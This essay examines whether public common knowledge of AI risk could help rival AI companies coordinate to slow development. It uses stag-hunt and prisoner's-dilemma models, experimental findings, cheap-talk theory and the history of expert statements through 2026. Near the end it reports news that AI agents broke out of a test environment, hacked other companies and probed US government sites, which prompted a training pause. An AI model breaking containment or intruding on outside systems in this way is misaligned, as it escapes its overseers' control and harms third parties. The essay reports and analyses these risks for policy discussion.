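# Critiques of the common-knowledge argument for coordination on AI risk

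## The argument that common knowledge of AI risk helps people coordinate

Several companies and the governments behind them are competing to build more capable AI. Many of the people building it fear that a system could escape human control, and some fear that it could cause human extinction. The common-knowledge argument concerns how the competitors might slow down together. A developer who sees the danger may continue anyway because it can't tell whether its rivals would slow down too. If the danger and everyone's concern about it were public, so that no developer could doubt that the others saw it, they might all slow down. Supporters of the argument hope that public statements signed by enough experts help bring this about.

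Critics object that companies still have reason to race even if they all know the danger. They also object that signing a statement requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't prove anything, and that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms already happening.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A group has *mutual knowledge* of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, even if they don't know that the others know. It has *common knowledge* when everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says it aloud. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the rest know, that the rest know that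 the rest know, and so on.

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people settle on shared ways of doing things. The mathematician Robert Aumann independently defined it in 1976.

### Two companies that can race or pace

Suppose two AI companies each choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (slowing development so that safety work can keep up). The table gives the payoff to the company making the choice. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

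| | The other company paces | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

A company does better by pacing if the other paces (4 versus 3) and by racing if the other races (2 versus 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, both pacing and both racing, in which neither company gains by changing only its own choice. Both companies would rather pace together, but doubt about whether the other will pace can prevent it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

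Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to the other company pacing. Pacing then brings 4*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A company that gives its rival a 50% chance of pacing expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would much prefer that both paced.

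Suppose that both companies are worried and have these payoffs, but each suspects that the other would race no matter what. If company A learns privately that B is worried, B still has doubts about A and may race, and A can work this out and race as well. If somebody then privately tells B that A is worried, the doubt moves up a level, because A doesn't know that B has heard. A public event removes the doubts at every level at once. Each company can raise its estimate above 2/3, knowing that the other has the same reason to raise its own.

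Common knowledge of AI risk can help people coordinate, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Even if two companies know everything about each other's worries, both racing remains an equilibrium. Common knowledge that both will pace themselves would settle the matter, but that requires more than common knowledge that both would like to. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who know they share this preference come to expect each other to act on it.

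### What people do in experiments

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues (2014) had participants play a stag hunt set in a market. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that came only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough.

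The researchers varied how news of a good price reached the two players. With private knowledge, a participant heard the price but didn't know what the partner knew. With shared knowledge, a messenger told both players, and the participant knew that the partner knew, or also knew that the partner knew that the participant knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market. Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%, from a 2016 lecture by co-author Steven Pinker.

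Cooperation rose less steeply in a replication. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, reports that Peters and colleagues ran the experiment again in 2019 with 247 participants. Cooperation rose from 39% with private knowledge to 43% and 55% at the two levels of shared knowledge, and to 70% with common knowledge. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size should be treated with some caution because the replicators excluded another 345 people, more than they kept.

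The size of the effect matters in the two-company game. Against a rival that paces 85% of the time, pacing has an expected payoff of 3.4 and racing 2.85. At the replication's 70%, the gap shrinks to 2.8 against 2.7, and at 50%, racing has the higher payoff. These figures are only an illustration, since strangers playing an online game for money are a poor model of companies with billions at stake. The experimenters also designed the game as a stag hunt, so their results can't show whether AI companies are in one.

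The effect extends beyond markets. De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* and found that people are sensitive to the same distinction when they decide whether to help as bystanders, when they use innuendo and when they judge someone's charity.

Nobody can keep track of an endless list of who knows what about whom. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people instead take a shortcut, treating anything that happens in plain view as something everyone knows that everyone knows. In one of their two studies, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. The researchers asked them about a belief nested 18 levels deep, too many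 for anyone to follow. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that a guard had grounds for the belief, compared with 17.5% when each guard had seen it without the other noticing.

The shortcut can lead people to act as if they have common knowledge when they don't. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants, using a game in which the crucial fact could never become common knowledge, only knowledge nested to some finite depth. Even at shallow depths, players acted as if they had common knowledge, claimed to be certain, and took heavy penalties when their partner chose differently. The researchers compare this to two hikers who have split their camping gear between them and must either both turn back from bad weather or both go on. One texts a warning and gets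 a reply. They both feel safe, although the one who replied can't be sure the reply arrived, and in theory no number of further confirmations would create common knowledge.

For AI, this is partly good news, because companies wouldn't need endless levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge to pace. But a company might also pace based on an understanding that its rival never shared, and end up with 0.

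### How people apply the idea to AI

The best-known attempt to create common knowledge about AI risk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), which the nonprofit published on 30 May 2023. The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of three rival companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

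In a short preamble, the Center said that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make this easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. This aim was public from the start, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quoted it when the statement came out. The aim is modest, because the drafters didn't predict that anyone would slow down after learning how many others were concerned.

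The organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* reused the formula almost word for word in October 2025. They hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. More than 850 public figures had signed when Davies (2025) reported on it for Euronews on 22 October, and the count has since passed 71,000. The signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The organisers were therefore counting people who want this development stopped, which is a stronger position than taking a risk seriously.

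*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed both statements, recounts an argument about what such a list is good for. Dean Ball, a critic of the 2025 statement, argued that any workable version of the ban would look much less attractive to sign. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first make it common knowledge that they care, and then work out specific plans. Alexander's defence is reasonable, but it makes common knowledge of concern a preparation for coordination. People would still have to devise the plans, and even people who oppose superintelligence may disagree about them all.

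John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of leading AI companies. He said he signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that the companies should start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

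Other supporters of the argument focus on the general public. If most people worry about AI but each thinks the worry is a fringe view, few speak up, and developers feel little disapproval. On this account, once the worried majority learns that it is a majority, it can put moral pressure on the minority who build the systems. There is some evidence for such a majority. Mowshowitz cites polling by the organisers of the 2025 statement in which 64% agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. This mechanism is different, because public disapproval would make racing less rewarding whatever a company expects its rivals to do.

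The most ambitious supporters want common knowledge to restrain developers where regulation can't. They doubt that governments will agree on worldwide rules for AI or enforce them, and they point out that people coordinate all the time with little enforcement. Most drivers would stop at a red light even without fines, because each relies on the others to do the same. A banknote has value because everyone expects everyone else to accept it. Similarly, the heads of the leading companies might stop racing if they all understood that the winner would probably build a system nobody could control, and each knew that the others understood this. They would also have to believe that stopping is possible, since a developer who thinks the technology is inevitable will want to be the one who builds it.

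Supporters of this view concede that much of the world knows about climate change and carries on regardless, and they would still like regulation, for instance of computing power, to deal with anyone who ignores the danger. In the traffic comparison, a driver who runs a red light risks an immediate crash, so knowing what other drivers will do is enough to deter them. A company that races alone, however, gets 3 in the game above, and it prefers to pace only because pacing together is worth 4. If racing alone were worth more than 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does.

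### What a signature makes common knowledge

These hopes conflate three facts that might become common knowledge: that many experts are worried, that the danger is real and of a certain size, and that the other developers will hold back. Common knowledge of each would have a different effect in the game of the two companies.

A company that learns its rival is worried can infer that the rival probably has stag-hunt payoffs too and isn't determined to race no matter what. Learning about the danger changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both companies discover that the risk is greater than they had thought, and take one point off every outcome in which anyone races. Pacing is then worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the rival paces, so pacing is better once *p* is above 1/2. The threshold was 2/3 before, so the greater danger makes restraint easier,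 but a company that puts *p* at 40% still races. If it learns that its rival will pace, *p* becomes 1, and pacing is better with these payoffs.

A public list of signatures directly establishes only that many experts are worried. It is some evidence about the danger, because the signers know the field, but the CAIS statement gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. The statement also contains no promise to hold anything back. From May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could each see publicly that the other two had signed, but each still had to guess whether the others would pace their AI development and what they expected him to do.

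## The objection that companies which know the danger still have reason to race

In the game described so far, an AI company that was sure its rival would pace had no reason to race. Some critics think this gets the incentives wrong, because a company may want to race most when its rival has stopped. It would then have the market to itself, and perhaps whatever military power advanced AI brings. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged.

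| | The other company paces | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

A company now does better by racing whether its rival paces (5 versus 4) or races (2 versus 0), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, the expected payoff is 2 + 3*p* from racing and 4*p* from pacing, so racing is better even when *p* is 1. Learning about its rival's intentions therefore doesn't change a company's choice. With common knowledge of these payoffs, both companies would still race, knowing that they would get 2 each instead of the 4 each they could have had if both had paced.

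People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma for reasons that apply equally to a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure the others had slowed. It would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis almost this question, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. If the executives meant what they said, the race would be a stag hunt.

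### How large a risk changes the game

The table leaves out the danger. Suppose that whenever either company races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *q*) against a pacing rival and 2(1 − *q*) against a racing one. The first falls below 4, the payoff when both pace, once *q* exceeds 0.2.

| Chance of disaster | Racing against a pacer | Racing against a racer | How sure a company must be that its rival will pace |
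|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 1.9 | It races even if certain |
| 20% | 4 | 1.6 | Certain |
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |

Above 20%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, so assurance that the rival will pace matters again. Both companies racing is still an equilibrium, because a company that paces while its rival races gets 0 and faces the same disaster.

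Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how likely the companies think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be. The 20% threshold assumes that a disaster is no worse for a company than being left behind. If a disaster counts as −20, the threshold falls to 4%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A developer who puts the risk at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma if a disaster is no worse than being left behind, and in a stag hunt if it counts as −20.

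Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model of two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their key variable is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it when the ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state would pause if the other did. Above 8.9, each would pause regardless, because a cautious state in this model still has some chance of winning safely. They take the expert statements and opinion polls since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. This is plausible, but polls of public worry don't measure how governments would estimate the ratio.

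The model also gives both states the same view of the danger, but real developers disagree about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table above, but company A puts the chance of disaster at 50% and company B puts it at 5%. B will race whatever A does. If A doesn't know B's view, it may still pace if it thinks B is at least 40% likely to pace too. Once B's view is common knowledge, A knows that B will race and races too, so common knowledge makes things worse in this case. A public statement vague enough for both companies to sign would hide the problem without solving it.

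In its bleakest version, the objection holds that no shared risk is large enough to stop the race. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits everyone. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why the shared risk doesn't change when firms rush in. A firm deciding when to move compares being first with being second, and its expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so the loss cancels out. The loss does affect whether the project is worth doing at all. When it is large enough, firms rush in even though they expect to end up worse off, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

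The loss cancels out because the firm compares only going first with going second, and ignores the case where nobody goes. In the two-company game, a company's choice doesn't change the chance of disaster if its rival is racing, but racing creates the risk if the rival is pacing. A company's reason to race therefore depends largely on whether it expects the dangerous system to be built even if it holds back. Tan proposes making the firm that deploys an unsafe system legally liable, a cost its rivals wouldn't share.

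### When rivals can watch each other

Each company in these tables chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study what this changes. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed of one, and each firm's capability accumulates over time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, where *g* is between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment. The rate at which this threatens to happen, called the hazard, rises or stays the same as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows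 at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows faster than if both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard is below this figure, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. When the hazard is between this figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, which is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races on, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is higher still, pacing remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing doesn't. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. (The hazard here is an average of sorts: the constant rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth what it is actually worth.)

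None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. In the lowest region, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants restraint. The public might still want it, because the model counts only the firms' profits. Wherever the firms prefer to pace together, they can sustain it, because if one starts racing, the other follows almost at once. A company can get the lone racer's payoff of 5 in the table above only if it can keep its rival from racing.

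This is the best theoretical reply to the objection, but it leaves a coordination problem in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead tries slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is small in this example, but the firm still races unless it expects its rival to slow down too. Common knowledge might remove its doubt about the rival. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing works. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

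The reply also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and their rivals may not know how good those models are. If neither firm ever found out the other's speed, the model's formulas would give these payoffs with the same growth rates, a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the discount rate of 3 from the example.

| | The other firm paces | The other firm races |
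|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Race** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

The prisoner's dilemma returns, and in the version that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the rival discovers the cheating, but only after a fixed delay. The firm that cheats uses the delay to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

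Watching a rival is less useful to a firm that distrusts it. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can hurt at intermediate trust, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Early stopping returns once detection is fast enough.

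An older, much-cited model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) supports the opposite view of transparency. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The more the winner has cut precautions, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. In one two-team case, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and differences in capability can affect the scores up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it reduces its precautions to stay ahead.

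In the model, public knowledge of capabilities can still be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile and capability matters little, though knowing nothing is always safest. But each team chooses only once, so none can use what it learns to match a rival's restraint. The model therefore supports keeping capabilities secret only if companies can't make or police a deal. It also supports the objection for a reason that has little to do with secrecy, since every team understands the danger perfectly and still cuts corners on safety.

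### The comparison with climate change

Critics of the common-knowledge argument can point to climate change. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project estimated that fossil fuels would release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, a record and roughly two-thirds more than in 1990. The usual explanation is that a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, and public agreement on the science doesn't change that.

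*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper by a consultant, ranks advanced AI as far harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons. But the ranking assumes that racing is the best strategy whatever others do, which is the point in dispute.

Experiments can vary the danger while holding everything else constant. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn climate negotiations from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and that groups then almost always cooperate. Uncertainty about how much damage the crossing would do made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain where the threshold lay.

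Barrett and Dannenberg's second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to prevent collective action. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. The experiment had five versions, each played by ten groups, and the threshold averaged 150 chips in every version.

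| Where the threshold lay | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows follows from the price of an expensive chip, which costs the buyer €0.95 net. When the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. When the range is 20 chips, the reduction is worth only €0.75, so each player would rather let someone else pay. All the players had the same instructions, and those in the failing groups understood the stakes as well as those in the successful groups, but they had no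 reason to pay for the last few chips themselves.

Players in that experiment bought chips only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play over ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, until a surprise warning in round six narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation and lowered the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably, while narrowing it to within 30% didn't help.

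AI looks more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, and the spread in researchers' estimates suggests that they are nowhere near 10% precision. If the experimental results also hold for AI, finding out which capabilities are dangerous would do more to encourage restraint than determining whether the disaster would be extinction or something milder.

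The experimental results may not carry over to AI companies. The players had to spend money to avert a catastrophe, while AI companies create the risk by going forward and can avoid adding to it by stopping. *Racing to Ruin* allows for a danger point that nobody can locate in advance, and two firms that trust and can see each other still stop before profits tempt them to continue forever. But the players in the ten-round experiment could also see each other's contributions, and large uncertainty still undermined cooperation, so relying on the theory alone would be unwise.

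Another reply is that domestic politics, rather than free-riding, explains the climate record. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments act when the domestic groups that gain from climate policy defeat those that lose, often without waiting to see what other countries do. If they are right, the climate record is weak evidence that common knowledge fails among parties who want to cooperate. It isn't reassuring about AI, though, because a slowdown would also have powerful losers. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI.

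Andre and colleagues doubt that the right common knowledge about climate exists. Their *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) found that 69% of people across 125 countries would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but that people thought only 43% of their fellow citizens would. The science may be common knowledge while the willingness to act on it isn't. This fits the distinction between knowing about a danger and knowing what others will do, and weakens the claim that the world has already tried common knowledge and failed. But saying yes in a survey is easy, and a government that learned of its citizens' willingness would still have to bear its own country's costs.

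### Which game the companies are in

Climate policy needs the cooperation of nearly 200 governments and billions of people, but Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that few people would have to agree on AI. She names Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, all of whom have warned of the danger, and asks whether they really couldn't arrange a mutual pause if they wanted one. She counts China's leader among the other necessary people, and asks what stops them from approaching him. Having fewer competitors does lower the risk in theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. But Grace's post consists mostly of questions, and some have discouraging answers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in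 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects were never close to the frontier, but a pause among the leaders would give the others time to catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing does not serve even the racer's own interests. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between two states and change its payoffs step by step.

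| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks include nuclear instability, a preventive war by the losing side, and misuse of AI that works as its owner intends. The winner might not dominate, because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might bring little military advantage. The final row is a stag hunt, in which holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to hold back too.

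They warn readers not to put weight on the exact numbers. Counting the risks, their first step, leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because they apply the risks only when both sides race. The incentive to race alone disappears only when they add doubt that a lead would bring domination. Someone who expects a small lead in AI to become permanent supremacy can therefore accept everything they write about the risks and still want to race. They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They call that certainty unrealistic, partly because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

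To tell which game the companies are in, it would help to know what a company gains by continuing after its rivals have verifiably stopped. The history of past leads in AI is relevant because a company gains little by racing alone if competitors regularly catch up within months. Companies' internal estimates of catastrophic risk would also help, particularly those they used when deciding whether to train or release a model, since a company gives something up by acting on them. Outside checks on how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones would be useful too.

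The most direct evidence would come from a real pause. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies. Even if rivals kept training during those weeks, that wouldn't prove they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they may have expected OpenAI to resume soon. A pause of fixed length that outsiders could verify would be a better test. The objection would look right if rivals who believed in the danger used the pause to pull ahead. If they slowed down as well, the main obstacle to coordination would have been companies' doubt about each other.

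## The objection that statements are cheap talk

If AI companies race because they doubt each other, they could tell each other that they will slow down. But any company can say that, whether or not it intends to. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody *cheap talk*, and critics put public statements about AI risk in this category.

### When free messages carry information

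Cheap talk can be informative. When two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that she will keep left, the other can believe her, because she gains nothing by misleading him. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two properties that make such messages believable, and the driver's signal has both. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want it believed only when it is true.

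In the stag hunt, a company's promise to pace is self-committing. If its rival believes the promise and paces, the company gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. But the promise isn't self-signalling. A company that plans to race, perhaps because it doubts that its rival will trust it, would still rather have the rival pace (3) than race (2). It would promise to pace whatever it planned to do, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. Aumann made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talk would help the players anyway.

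Talk does help in the laboratory, though how much depends on the payoffs. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs choose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both took it and nothing if only one did. In the later rounds, no pairs reached the better outcome without messages. The share rose to 53% when one player could announce a choice and to 91% when both could. This was an easy test for talk, because a player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the partner did and so had no reason to lie.

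Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared a game of that kind with one like Aumann's, in which even a player who chooses the safe option gains if the partner takes the risk. Agreements were more fragile in Aumann's version, as he had predicted. But Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found that messages could still bring players to the better outcome in such a game if the sender spoke before choosing, though they worked less well if the sender had already chosen. This is discouraging for AI, because companies have usually committed money to data centres and training runs before their executives call for restraint.

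### What makes a promise believable

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because it would not be worth the cost to someone without that intent. Suppose two companies will both race unless one does something expensive that convinces the other to pace. Convincing its rival gains a company 2 if it means to pace (4 instead of 2), but only 1 if it means to race (3 instead of 2). A signal that costs between 1 and 2 is therefore worth sending only for a company that means to pace, so its rival can believe it.

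This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5. A company then gains 3 by deceiving its rival, which is more than an honest company gains by convincing its rival. A company that planned to cheat would therefore give up at least as much to be believed as an honest one would.

### What signers did after 2023

The CAIS statement was an almost pure case of cheap talk because it named no action, so the executives who signed it had no commitment to break. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, six weeks after the statement, and Google released Gemini, built by Hassabis's lab, on 6 December. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its rules for handling dangerous models to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

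A statement that calls for a specific action doesn't guarantee that its signers will show restraint either. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The signers may still have been sincere, because a company that fears the danger but doubts its rivals would also keep racing. OpenAI's 2025 revision fits that description, since it made the company's caution depend on that of other companies. But this record is evidence that common knowledge of concern wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

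### The calls of 2026

The employees' letter that Schulman signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026 with over 1,100 signatures. The signers wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but didn't yet call for one. He reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

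Mowshowitz thinks the drafters said as much as they could without losing signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. The vague wording attracted more signers but made each signature less informative. The admission about competitive pressure is more believable than a promise would have been, because a company trying to trick its rivals into slowing down would be unlikely to say that it won't slow down alone.

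On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training.

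The replies came within nine hours, according to a timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Leaders of four rival companies had now endorsed slower development in view of each other. These endorsements were closer than the 2023 statement to what supporters of the common-knowledge argument want, because they concerned what the companies should do. Still, nobody said how much they would slow down or when.

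David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the established companies. Sacks was in effect asking for a costly signal, which is reasonable. A company that slowed down alone would show that it meant what it said, but one that didn't might be either insincere or afraid of getting the payoff of 0 for pacing alone. Amodei had already set a similar limit for the US companies together, writing that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead.

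President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Later in September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His position was a serious setback for Amodei's second and third steps, which depend on governments. The first step did better, and by the end of November Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry.

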